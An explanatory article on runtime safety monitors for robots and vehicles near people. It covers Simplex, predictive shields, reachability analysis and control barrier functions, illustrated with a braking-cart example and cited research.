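# Runtime Safety Monitors That Predict the Consequences of Actions for Robots and Vehicles near People

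## What does a runtime safety monitor do?

A runtime safety monitor is a device, usually a program, that sits between a machine's controller and its motors. While the machine runs, the monitor checks each proposed action and changes or refuses those that could lead to harm. Engineers have built such monitors for robot arms, road vehicles, aircraft and walking robots. Researchers also call them safety filters, shields or run time assurance. Many monitors predict where a proposed action could lead and intervene while harm is still avoidable.

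A monitor needs to predict collisions because they can become unavoidable before contact. Suppose a cart drives at 2 m/s towards a person who is standing still, and its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m. If the cart is 0.9 m from the person when it starts braking, it hits them at about 0.6 m/s even with full braking.

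The failure set is the set of states that must never occur, in this case the cart touching the person. A safety envelope is a set of states from which the machine can still avoid the failure set indefinitely. When the cart is 0.9 m from the person and moving at 2 m/s, it is outside the failure set but also outside any safety envelope. At the same distance and 1 m/s, it would need only 0.25 m to stop, so it could stop before reaching the person. Whether the cart is safe therefore depends on its speed as well as its distance.

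*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "potential collision states" for states in which a collision has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. Its example is a vehicle that starts 8 m from an obstacle at 6 m/s, under a controller that never brakes. The vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 3.6 m to stop. The monitor does not intervene until the vehicle is 3.6 m from the obstacle, then brakes fully.

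### The control loop and its terms

The state of a system is a list of quantities that are enough to predict its behaviour. For the cart, these are its distance from the person and its speed. An action is whatever the controller can set directly, such as a motor torque or a braking force. A control cycle is one round of sensing, deciding and acting. Each action changes what the sensors measure next, so the cycles form a closed loop (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). One machine can run several cycles at once. On the humanoid robot in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), laser scans arrive 10 times a second, a learned program chooses joint positions 50 times a second, and a simpler controller drives the joints towards those positions 1,000 times a second.

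The task controller is the program that proposes actions to get the job done. It may be a neural network, and nobody needs to trust it. The fallback is the manoeuvre that the monitor keeps available for when it refuses an action, which for the cart is full braking.

A disturbance is anything that makes the machine behave differently from the model used to predict it, such as wind, a worn motor or an error in the model itself. Suppose the cart's brakes can slow it at anywhere from 1.6 to 2 m/s². A monitor that has to be right in the worst case must assume 1.6 m/s², which increases the stopping distance to 1.25 m. A monitor can instead assign probabilities to disturbances and accept a small chance of failure. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) consider this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, where the rare events that probability estimates tend to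 miss may be fatal.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a machine is designed to operate and its safety claims are meant to hold. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking, the cart needs 2 m to stop, and an envelope computed for dry floors can no longer be relied on to protect people. Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee only rules out a particular kind of failure under stated conditions. They are responding to the objection, sometimes raised by critics, that such guarantees promise absolute safety, which is impossible.

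### Checking and intervening

A monitor checks whether the machine would still be inside its safety envelope after the proposed action. If it would, the monitor allows the action unchanged. Otherwise, some monitors switch to the fallback, and others choose the allowed action closest to the one proposed. A fallback may never run in a machine's whole working life, but the proof that the monitor keeps the machine safe indefinitely depends on the fallback staying available.

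The range of actions the monitor allows depends on the state. Suppose the cart is again travelling at 2 m/s with reliable brakes, and its control cycle lasts 0.1 s. At 1.3 m from the person, it may accelerate at up to 0.9 m/s² for one cycle and still be able to stop in time. At 1.2 m it may hold its speed. At 1.1 m it must brake at roughly 1 m/s² or harder, and at 1 m it must brake fully.

This moving limit is the action boundary. It separates the actions that would keep the machine inside its safety envelope, given its present state, from those that would not. The envelope is a set of states, which an engineer could draw once for the cart as a region on a chart of distance against speed. The action boundary is a limit on the cart's acceleration, and it shifts from one cycle to the next.

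A predictive shield checks which side of the boundary an action is on. In each cycle, it computes where the proposed action, followed by the fallback, would lead. For the cart, that means 0.1 s of the proposed acceleration and then full braking. The shield allows the action if the cart is predicted to stop before reaching the person. Other monitors compute an envelope in advance and consult it while the machine runs. The shield doesn't need a precomputed envelope, which is much of its appeal for machines that are too complicated for that approach.

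### Speed caps, contact detectors and prediction

Many machines carry simpler safety devices, such as a fixed speed cap. The device cuts any command beyond the limit back to the limit, which control engineers call clamping. A cap takes no account of where people are. The cart at 0.9 m complies with a cap of 2 m/s and still hits the person. A cap of 0.5 m/s would shrink the stopping distance to about 6 cm, but the cart would also have to move that slowly through an empty hall.

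A detector that reacts to contact has the opposite weakness. A switch in the cart's bumper can trigger the brakes only once the failure has happened. Devices that react late can still work well where there is room between the first sign of trouble and the damage. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, give the examples of a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too large, and anti-lock brakes, which start pumping when the wheels skid. They sorted the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states that bring damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. A reactive device relies on the hazardous zone being wide enough to turn back in. The cart at full speed has no such room once its bumper touches someone. (Where the contact itself is gentle enough to be harmless, a contact detector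 becomes useful again, and some robot arms rely on this.)

A predictive monitor acts on what it predicts will happen. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The task controller in this case was a human, but the system responds to a predicted crash whatever its cause, so it would have worked equally well against a faulty autopilot.

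### Why the monitor is separate: the Simplex architecture

The case for using a separate monitor, rather than building safety into the task controller itself, owes much to the computer scientist Lui Sha. It began with factories that were afraid to change their software. In one story from the 1995 report, a research department improved a production process and showed on a pilot plant that the improvement worked. The factory never adopted it, because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought production down and cost thousands of dollars.

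If several computers run copies of a control program and vote, installing a new version on a minority of them improves nothing, because the old copies outvote it. If a majority receives the new version, a bug in it makes the whole system fail. Sha's group proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller protects the system from faults in a complicated one. In plants that need a safety unit, the new program can reach the rest of the system only through that unit, which can therefore lock the plant in a safe state. The group demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and add any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that the changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse.

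Sha named the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", the title of a paper that Crenshaw (2008) dates to 2001. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The system runs the fast program and quickly checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the system uses the slow program instead. The result is always correct, no matter who wrote the fast program.

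Control is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering or braking command is the right one. Sha observed that the monitor only needs to establish that the simple controller can still handle the state after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to a state the simple controller can't handle, and accepts the rest without knowing whether they are right. Sha saw the same pattern in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller was to stay within the range that a second controller, based on the long-proven control laws of the 747, could stabilise.

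Simplex designs for learned controllers keep these parts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists a safe controller, a high-performance controller without any guarantee, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the safe controller does not have to be able to do the job. For example, braking can be the cart's fallback even though it will never deliver the load.

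In practice, a runtime monitor makes verification easier. Hobbs and colleagues point out that proving the monitor correct gets no harder as the task controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the controller. This may be the only workable arrangement for a neural network that its makers retrain every few weeks. According to Sha, the arrangement requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the design assumes.

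Strict separation also tends to make a monitor more cautious, because a monitor built only from components that engineers can verify often detects less than the learned system it supervises. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, describes an earlier monitor for automated cars that could intervene only by bringing the car to a full stop. Its caution could make driving considerably worse even when the learned perception had made no mistake. Safety standards bar such a monitor from using learned outputs that can't be verified. The paper derives conditions under which the monitor could use some of these outputs and still keep its safety guarantee. For example, it could use lane markings from a detector that works independently of the obstacle detection being monitored.

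### What a perfect monitor would cost

It is natural to suppose that a monitor trades performance for safety. Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal one does not. Let E be the largest possible safety envelope, and let A(x) be the set of actions that, from state x, keep the next state inside E under every disturbance allowed for. A perfect monitor passes each action in A(x) unchanged and replaces any other action with one from A(x). Then, for a machine that starts inside E:

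best performance of any safe controller = best performance of any controller at all, acting through the perfect monitor

A controller that stays safe forever can only use actions from A(x), since any other action could take the machine to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. The monitor never changes actions from A(x), so the best safe controller performs exactly as well with the monitor as without it. No other controller can do better with the monitor, because every controller is safe when monitored. Engineers can therefore design the monitor without knowing the task, and the task controller without worrying about safety.

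Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, extended the result to programs that learn by trial and reward. If the learning method converges and training always starts inside the envelope, the long-run reward of a program trained with a perfect monitor approaches that of the best safe strategy. They tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. A monitor that computed the car's motion ahead to a full stop allowed no violations during training, and the final reward matched or beat that of programs trained without a monitor. A monitor that relied on a learned estimate of safety reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

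The theorem applies to the best controller that could be used with the monitor, and doesn't guarantee that an existing controller will perform well with it. A controller that keeps pushing the system toward the safety boundary can cause rapid switching between its own commands and the fallback, which engineers call chattering. Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated car task, where the task controller achieved an average return of 19.2 when trained with their learned monitor in the loop and 9.0 when trained without it. So the two parts can be designed separately, but the task controller should still be trained with the monitor on.

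The larger difficulty is that hardly anyone can compute a perfect monitor. The standard method divides the space of states into a grid and works out whether failure is avoidable from each cell. With 100 steps per variable, the cart's two variables give 10,000 cells. Six variables give a trillion, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has 58 variables for its joint angles and speeds alone.

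Many designers therefore use a smaller envelope that they can prove is safe, and accept that the monitor will refuse some safe actions. A small envelope is easy to find, because a robot that stays still in a clear spot will not collide with fixed obstacles. Finding a large one is much harder, and early automated cars sometimes took the exit ramp because they could not ensure a safe merge onto a moderately busy motorway.

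Others approximate the perfect monitor with a neural network and give up the proof. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid stayed out of the areas reserved for people in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated walks, compared with 80.37% without a monitor, and kept 97% of its unmonitored return. Two walks ended in the failure set, and the method gives no formal bound on how often this would happen. The demonstrations on the physical robot used boxes in place of people and produced no failure statistics.

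## How can checking one action at a time keep a machine safe indefinitely?

A monitor checks one action in each control cycle, every tenth of a second. Its guarantee covers an endless series of actions because the safety envelope is what control engineers call invariant, meaning that from every state in the envelope, some action keeps the machine in the envelope under any disturbance the design allows for. A cycle that starts inside the envelope can therefore end inside it, and the next cycle starts from there.

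### Crossing out the dangerous states

Invariance is easiest to see in a world small enough to list every state. Suppose a vehicle and a person share a narrow corridor of square cells. The vehicle's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per turn. Each turn, it keeps its speed or changes it by one, then moves towards the person at the resulting speed. The person responds by staying put or moving one cell in either direction. A state consists of the vehicle's speed and its distance from the person, where a distance of 1 means neighbouring cells. The failure set contains every state in which the vehicle has run into the person while moving.

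From some states outside the failure set, the person can force a collision whatever the vehicle does. At speed 2 and distance 2, the vehicle can at best slow to speed 1. It advances one cell, the person steps towards it, and they collide. An engineer can go through all the states and cross out each one from which the person can force a collision this turn. On a second pass, the engineer treats the crossed-out states as failures too. At speed 3 and distance 5, for example, the vehicle can slow to speed 2, but the person can then cut the distance to 2, which gives a state crossed out on the first pass. On a third pass, there is nothing more to cross out.

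| Vehicle's speed | Distances crossed out in pass 1 | Distances crossed out in pass 2 | Distances that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | all |
| 1 | none | none | 1 or more |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | none | 3 or more |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 | 6 or more |

The remaining states are the largest possible safety envelope for this corridor. The shield allows a move if it leads to a remaining state whichever step the person takes. At speed 2 and distance 8, the vehicle may hold its speed, which leaves at least 5 cells. It may not accelerate to speed 3, which could leave only 4. The vehicle never runs out of allowed moves, because the procedure would have crossed out any state without one.

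The example treats a person walking into a standing vehicle as harmless. Otherwise the procedure would cross out every state, because a vehicle that cannot reverse cannot escape a person who keeps walking towards it. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that no shield exists where no action is safe, and that the practical remedy is to relax the safety requirement if possible. They describe crossing out states as solving a game between the machine and its environment. The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the game, and the best current methods handle billions of states.

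In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. They adapted a 2015 proposal by Bloem and colleagues for enforcing safety rules on a system while it runs. They proved that their shield prevents every violation as long as the environment behaves in ways its abstract model allows, and that it forbids an action only if some behaviour allowed by that model could then lead to a violation. In one test, a robot on a grid of 15 by 9 cells had to visit two regions while another agent circled the centre. The shield took 0.6 seconds to compute, and only the learners without a shield ended up with negative rewards.

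The same procedure can enforce rules that involve time. Another of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank whose inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second when open and must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100.

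Later researchers extended shields to continuous quantities, to sensors that show only part of the state, and to groups of machines. A continuous space has infinitely many states, so nobody can check one by one that each has a safe action. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a way to prove that they all do. Few people who train learning programs know how to build a shield, so Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that computes one from a model and connects it to standard training tools. In a simulated chase, a learner with a worst-case shield soon reached its goal and kept clear of its pursuer, while a learner without one kept getting caught. The software stores every state separately, which limits it to small problems.

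### Model predictive shielding

Crossing out states in advance is hopeless for a machine that meets new surroundings every day. The positions of all obstacles belong to the state, so each new obstacle multiplies the number of states. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed checking only the state that the machine is about to enter. The monitor needs a fallback and a set of resting states in which the fallback can keep the machine safe for ever. In every control cycle it then does the following:

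1. It simulates the proposed action for one cycle.
2. From the state this leads to, it simulates the fallback, up to a fixed number of steps.
3. It checks the whole simulated path against the failure set.
4. If the path is clear and ends in a safe resting state, it executes the proposed action for one cycle and keeps the simulated fallback in reserve.
5. Otherwise it carries on with the fallback that it verified last.

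The cart from the previous section can brake at 2 m/s² and has a control cycle of 0.1 s. It is travelling at 2 m/s toward a person standing still 1.3 m away, and the task controller proposes to hold that speed. One more cycle would bring the cart to 1.1 m from the person, and it needs 1.0 m to stop, so the monitor allows the action. In the next cycle, the task controller proposes the same action again. This would bring the cart to 0.9 m, less than the 1.0 m it needs to stop, so the monitor rejects the action and applies the brakes. It had verified one cycle earlier that braking from this point would be safe, and the cart stops 0.1 m from the person.

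The task controller can regain control before the cart stops completely. Once the cart has slowed below 1 m/s, a cycle at constant speed covers less than the spare 0.1 m, so the monitor can allow one again. Bastani describes this return of control as a key feature of the method.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that moves to the right while balancing a pole, which had to stay within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The learned controller was trained on runs of 200 steps and, without a shield, kept the pole within the limit on runs of that length. On runs of 1,000 steps, the pole spent almost no time within the limit. With the shield, the pole stayed within the limit on both kinds of run, but on the short runs the cart covered less ground than it did without the shield. The proof does not strictly cover this test, because the part of the method that keeps the pole upright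 relies on an approximate formula for the motion.

Model predictive shielding can also refuse safe actions. Suppose a cart is crossing a walkway. Braking now would leave it in the path of an approaching cyclist, but driving on for another second would take it clear. The monitor refuses to let it drive on, because its check always assumes that the fallback starts at the end of the next cycle. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare this with gatekeeper, which tries many switching times and picks the latest one that works. Gatekeeper would let the cart finish crossing, provided that the cart follows the simulated plan for that second. Kim and colleagues prove that model predictive shielding is the special case with a single switching time, so gatekeeper never intervenes where model predictive shielding would not. A monitor can also refuse less by having more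 fallbacks. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several in parallel and selects from those whose predicted paths are safe. Its tests include a small rover driving among pedestrians.

### The general theorem

The crossed-out table and the simulated braking path look like different devices, but the same argument proves both safe. Hsu and colleagues, whose review the previous section drew on, put it in a general form. Let x be the state, u an action and d a disturbance from a set D of those allowed for. The next state is f(x, u, d). Let F be the failure set and π(x) the action that the fallback takes in state x. Finally, let S be the set of all states from which the fallback keeps the machine out of F for ever, under every sequence of disturbances from D. The monitor has to satisfy two conditions:

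- If an action u passes the check in state x, then x is not in F, and f(x, u, d) is in S for every d in D.
- The monitor executes only actions that pass the check. If it has none, it executes π(x).

**Theorem.** If the starting state x₀ is in S, then no later state xₖ is in F, for any task controller and any disturbances from D.

The proof shows by induction that every state the machine reaches is in S. The first state x₀ is in S by assumption. Suppose that xₖ is in S. If the monitor executes an action that passed the check, xₖ₊₁ is in S by the first condition. If it executes the fallback, xₖ₊₁ is in S because S contains the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe forever, and if it can do so from xₖ, it can still do so one step later. No state in S is also in F, so the machine never fails.

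The proof still works if the check is overcautious and rejects an action that would have led to S. The check may even reject the fallback's own action, for example when the simulation stops a few steps before the cart comes to rest, so the second condition requires the monitor to execute the fallback anyway. Hsu and colleagues state a slightly weaker condition, which restricts the monitor only in states where the fallback itself passes the check. On its own, their condition would leave a gap in the induction when the check rejects the fallback.

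When disturbances are possible, the monitor computes a reachable set for each future step instead of a single simulated path. It starts with all the states that the proposed action could lead to, then applies the fallback to each. It allows the action if none of these sets overlaps the failure set and the last one lies entirely within the safe resting states. The cart with uncertain brakes from the previous section (1.6 to 2 m/s²) may need 1.25 m to stop. At 1.3 m from the person, the monitor no longer allows the cart to hold its speed, so it brakes one cycle earlier than before and stops between 0.05 m and 0.3 m from them.

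Hsu and colleagues also apply the theorem to a robot exploring a building without a map. The monitor treats any space the robot has not yet seen as occupied, and refuses any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space known to be free. The robot stays safe among fixed obstacles, however little of the building it has seen, because new observations can only add to the known free space.

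### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if the machine starts in S. If someone switches the cart from manual to automatic control at 0.9 m and 2 m/s, no monitor can prevent the collision. Designers usually meet this condition by starting the machine at rest in a clear spot. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) does this with its shield for robot arms.

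The bounds on disturbances also have to be true. If the monitor assumes braking of 2 m/s² but the worn brakes deliver 1.6 m/s², the cart that starts braking at 1.1 m hits the person at about 0.7 m/s. If the brakes are fine but the person walks towards the cart at 1 m/s, they cover another metre during the second the cart spends braking, and 1.1 m is again far too little. In both cases the proof is still correct, but its assumptions don't match the real cart or person. Shields on a grid have the same weakness. Alshiekh and colleagues built their game so that any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the machine, so the shield isn't required to protect anyone from it. Such behaviour is at least visible, and a single instance shows that the model is wrong.

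*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a neural network to represent the envelope and formally verifies that the fallback keeps the machine inside it. The verification uses a second neural network that approximates how the machine moves under the fallback. To apply the result to a physical machine, an engineer would still have to bound the difference between that approximation and the real motion.

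The fallback has to work when the monitor switches to it, but it often shares motors and brakes with the task controller, so one broken part can disable both. The machine also has to be able to stay in its resting state. A cart can stand still with its power off, but an upright pole falls at the slightest push, so Bastani gave the pole a balancing controller and computed a region around the upright position from which that controller provably recovers. Stopping may itself be dangerous, for instance in fast traffic, as a later section discusses.

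The machine keeps moving while the monitor computes, so Bastani sets a time limit. If the check does not finish within that limit, the monitor treats it as failed and uses the fallback. The monitor can brake safely without a new result because it verified the fallback in the previous cycle. But the fallback must start immediately. If the refusal at 1.1 m reaches the brakes one cycle late, the cart is already at 0.9 m, too close to stop. Thumm and Althoff avoid the delay by checking each step of the motion while the robot carries out the previous one.

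Finally, the theorem counts time in steps, while people and machines move continuously. A car at 20 m/s covers 2 m in a tenth of a second. A check that covers only the end of each cycle could approve driving through a pedestrian, because the car is just in front of the pedestrian at the end of one cycle and just past them at the end of the next. The simple cart avoids this problem because it drives straight at a person who stands still, so it is always closest at the end of the cycle. In general, the check has to cover the whole path, as in the version by Kim and colleagues. A program that tests only a finite number of points has to add a margin for the movement between them.

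### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee that no failure will occur under any disturbance in D. With a probabilistic guarantee, the probability of avoiding failure is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the designer chooses. A designer may have to accept a probabilistic guarantee when no useful action is safe in the worst case. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that can't rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies very erratically. Sensor failure is another example, since a monitor designed on the assumption that sensors always fail could never let the machine move.

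Predictive shields can also be probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) deals with machines whose motion the program has to learn from data. Its shield accepts a state if the fallback has a high probability of returning the machine to safety from there. Running the shield's computation at every step takes up most of the training time.

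Small risks add up over many cycles. Suppose each cycle carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. At ten cycles a second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 cycles, and the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^288,000, or about 25%. That chance approaches 100% as the machine keeps running. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend limiting most probabilistic guarantees to a set period, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

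A deeper difficulty is that the induction no longer works. The machine is either in S or not, and an approved action does not use up any of that safety, but each risky action uses up part of the total risk permitted. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a machine that takes four steps and may fail with a total probability of at most 0.1. At each step it can choose a risk-free action or one that fails with probability 0.1. A shield that only looks ahead can approve the risky action every time, since the machine could always avoid further risk afterwards. A task controller that takes the risky action at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%.

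Many probabilistic shields in use work like this. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, for example, the designer limits the risk of each action, which the program calculates by assuming that the machine will act as safely as possible afterwards. A limit above zero therefore does not cap the risk of a whole run. Pranger and Könighofer tested limits of 1% and 0.1% on a simulated slippery path beside lava. Learners with a shield fell into the lava only a few times, while those without one kept falling in throughout training.

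Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that remembering how much risk the machine has already taken is not enough to make a shield perfect. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a vehicle into hall A or hall B. Each hall has a careful route and a reckless one, and the reckless one always ends in a collision. The total risk of collision may be at most 50%. A controller that is reckless in only one hall meets this limit, but one that is reckless in both always crashes. If the controller picks the reckless route in hall A, the shield cannot tell whether this is acceptable, because that depends on what the controller would have done in hall B. Allowing the reckless route in both halls lets the risk reach 100%, while forbidding it in either hall interferes with a controller that was within the limit.

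The worst-case shield of Alshiekh and colleagues can be both completely safe and as permissive as possible, but a probabilistic shield has to give up some safety or some permissiveness. Heck and colleagues built one shield that assumes the best about the paths not taken. It never interferes with an acceptable controller, but it can exceed the risk limit. Another assumes the worst and always respects the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. They got better results by building a shield from records of earlier runs, adding a permission only when the total risk stayed within the limit. Such a shield can need a great many records before it becomes permissive.

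Worst-case guarantees avoid this arithmetic, but the designer must still judge what is likely. The corridor shield was designed for a person who takes at most one step per turn. If the person can take two, the vehicle needs a distance of 8 cells instead of 6 at top speed, and 4 instead of 3 at speed 2. Although the proof contains no probabilities, a designer who keeps the smaller distances accepts the risk that someone will run.

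## How is the limit on allowed actions computed?

In the corridor example, the monitor could look up the allowed moves in a table of states an engineer had already checked. A real cart's distance and speed vary continuously, so its monitor must calculate the limit on allowed actions from the current state. Engineers mostly use one of three methods. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safety envelope in advance, control barrier functions limit how fast a margin of safety can shrink, and predictive safety filters search for a safe plan in every control cycle.

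The cart can illustrate all three. It drives at speed v towards a person standing still d metres away. The action u is the cart's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The brakes can decelerate it at up to b = 2 m/s², and a control cycle lasts 0.1 s.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

This method treats safety as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who chooses the disturbances. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs pioneered the study of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Hsu and colleagues describe an idea of his that the method still relies on. Isaacs replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a pursuer catches an evader with the numerical question of how close the pursuer gets, and showed that the best strategies in this second game are also the best in the first.

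Let g(x) be the margin in state x, negative when x is in the failure set. For the cart, g is the distance d. For a monitor, the value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state x onward if the controller does its best to keep the margin large and the opponent does its best to make it small. If V(x) is at least zero, the controller can avoid failure forever, so the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safety envelope.

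A computer finds V by working backwards from the end of a period of H control cycles. With w for the disturbance, since d now stands for distance, the recursion is:

V_H(x) = g(x)

V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of [ min over w of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) ] }

At the end of the period, a state's value is its present margin. One cycle earlier, the computer tries every action, finds the worst disturbance for each, and looks up the value of the resulting state. It keeps the action whose worst case has the highest value. The outer minimum then takes the smaller of that value and the present margin, because a good margin later can't make up for a collision now.

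Suppose the cart is travelling at 2 m/s with reliable brakes. The best action is always full braking. The first cycle of braking takes the cart 0.19 m forward, so the first backward pass lowers the value from d to d − 0.19 m. The second cycle covers 0.17 m and the third 0.15 m, which gives d − 0.36 m and then d − 0.51 m. After ten passes the value is d − 1.00 m, and further passes change nothing because the cart has stopped. For any speed, the result is

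V = d − v²/(2b),

the distance to the person minus the stopping distance. If the opponent can weaken the brakes to 1.6 m/s², the value at 2 m/s falls to d − 1.25 m.

The monitor then allows a proposed action if V will still be at least zero afterward, whatever the disturbance. Otherwise it executes the action whose worst-case outcome is best. For the cart, this rule makes the same decisions as the predictive shield in the previous section, because full braking is the best possible fallback. With a poorer fallback, the shield would have to intervene earlier.

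The computer stores V on a grid, so its values are slightly wrong between grid points. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, therefore recommend switching when V falls to a small positive number instead of zero. Their example is a pendulum that a weak motor has to keep upright. Computing V on a grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute on an ordinary laptop, and they used a buffer of 0.02 to allow for the numerical error.

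### Why six variables are the limit

The first section gave a practical limit of about six variables for grid methods, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) still gives that limit. With six variables and 100 grid points for each, one copy of V needs about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes per number, and the computer has to visit every point on every pass. Halving the spacing to make the result more accurate would multiply the storage by 64.

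Six variables are quickly used up when people are nearby. For a cart on an open floor, each person adds two coordinates for their position relative to the cart, so three people and the cart's own speed already require seven variables.

The stored solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) needed 53 to 248 milliseconds to solve a three-variable problem again for a new scene, which is too slow for a monitor that runs 100 times a second. Faster hardware helps with small problems, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor while the robot operates. But computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so if each variable is divided into 100 steps, a computer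 100 times as fast can handle only one more variable.

A neural network can represent V without a grid. A method called DeepReach trains the network on sampled states and penalises it wherever its output violates the continuous-time version of the recursion, so the correct values don't have to be known beforehand. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained networks in a related way on problems with up to 80 variables. They also tested a learned filter on a small physical racing car with a top speed of 1.5 m/s. The car completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, while the same controller without the filter had three collisions on its first lap.

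With such networks, designers can no longer tell where the computed values are wrong. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports that a learned value function can be far from the true one even when its training error looks low. An error is more serious when the network classifies an unsafe state as safe, because the monitor can then let the machine drive into a collision. The opposite error only restricts the machine unnecessarily. Jang and Xiao prove that in problems without disturbances, a network that fits the equation almost everywhere can still be wrong, and that its errors then always overstate safety.

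Jang and Xiao therefore trained a network to identify as many safe states as possible, while penalising it for breaking a condition that would keep its value below the true one. In tests with a simple model of a car, their method was the only one of seven with no collisions and no unsafe states marked safe in nine types of scene. The others had collision rates of up to 14.6%. Their method failed in some scenes that were more crowded. With a simulated drone among dense obstacles, it recognised only 79% of the states known to be safe and still collided in 0.16% of runs. Jang and Xiao don't claim a formal guarantee.

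Several methods recover part of the guarantee after training. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a limit on how badly the network violates the equation, and derives one set that is certainly too small and another that is certainly too large. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) computes a deliberately small envelope with a probabilistic certificate, then recovers some of the missing states while the machine runs. Feng and colleagues used a statistical test to certify almost the whole envelope that their network had learned for a drone flying through a gate, but only to the standard that at most 1% of the envelope's states lead to failure. That is impressive for a system with 13 variables, but the standard is hardly strict enough for a machine that is near people all day.

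### Control barrier functions

The switching rule leaves the task controller alone until the last moment and then brakes as hard as possible. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safety envelope and zero at its edge, and the monitor allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The designer chooses α, a positive number in units of 1/s. With α = 1/s and a margin of 0.3 m, the margin may shrink by at most 0.3 m/s. The permitted rate falls as the margin shrinks, so h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. At the edge of the envelope, the condition reduces to the one in a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942, which states that a system stays inside a set with a smooth edge exactly when its motion at the edge never points outwards.

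For the cart, the best choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the same formula as V. The distance shrinks at speed v, and accelerating at u lengthens the stopping distance at a rate of vu/b. So dh/dt = −v − vu/b, and solving the condition for u gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table below compares this limit with the switching rule's limit for a cart moving at 2 m/s, with α = 1/s. A negative number means the cart must brake at least that hard.

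| Distance to the person | Limit on u under the switching rule | Limit on u under the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 13 m/s² | 0 |
| 2 m | 6.6 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| 1.3 m | 0.9 m/s² | −1.7 m/s² |
| 1.1 m | −1.0 m/s² | −1.9 m/s² |
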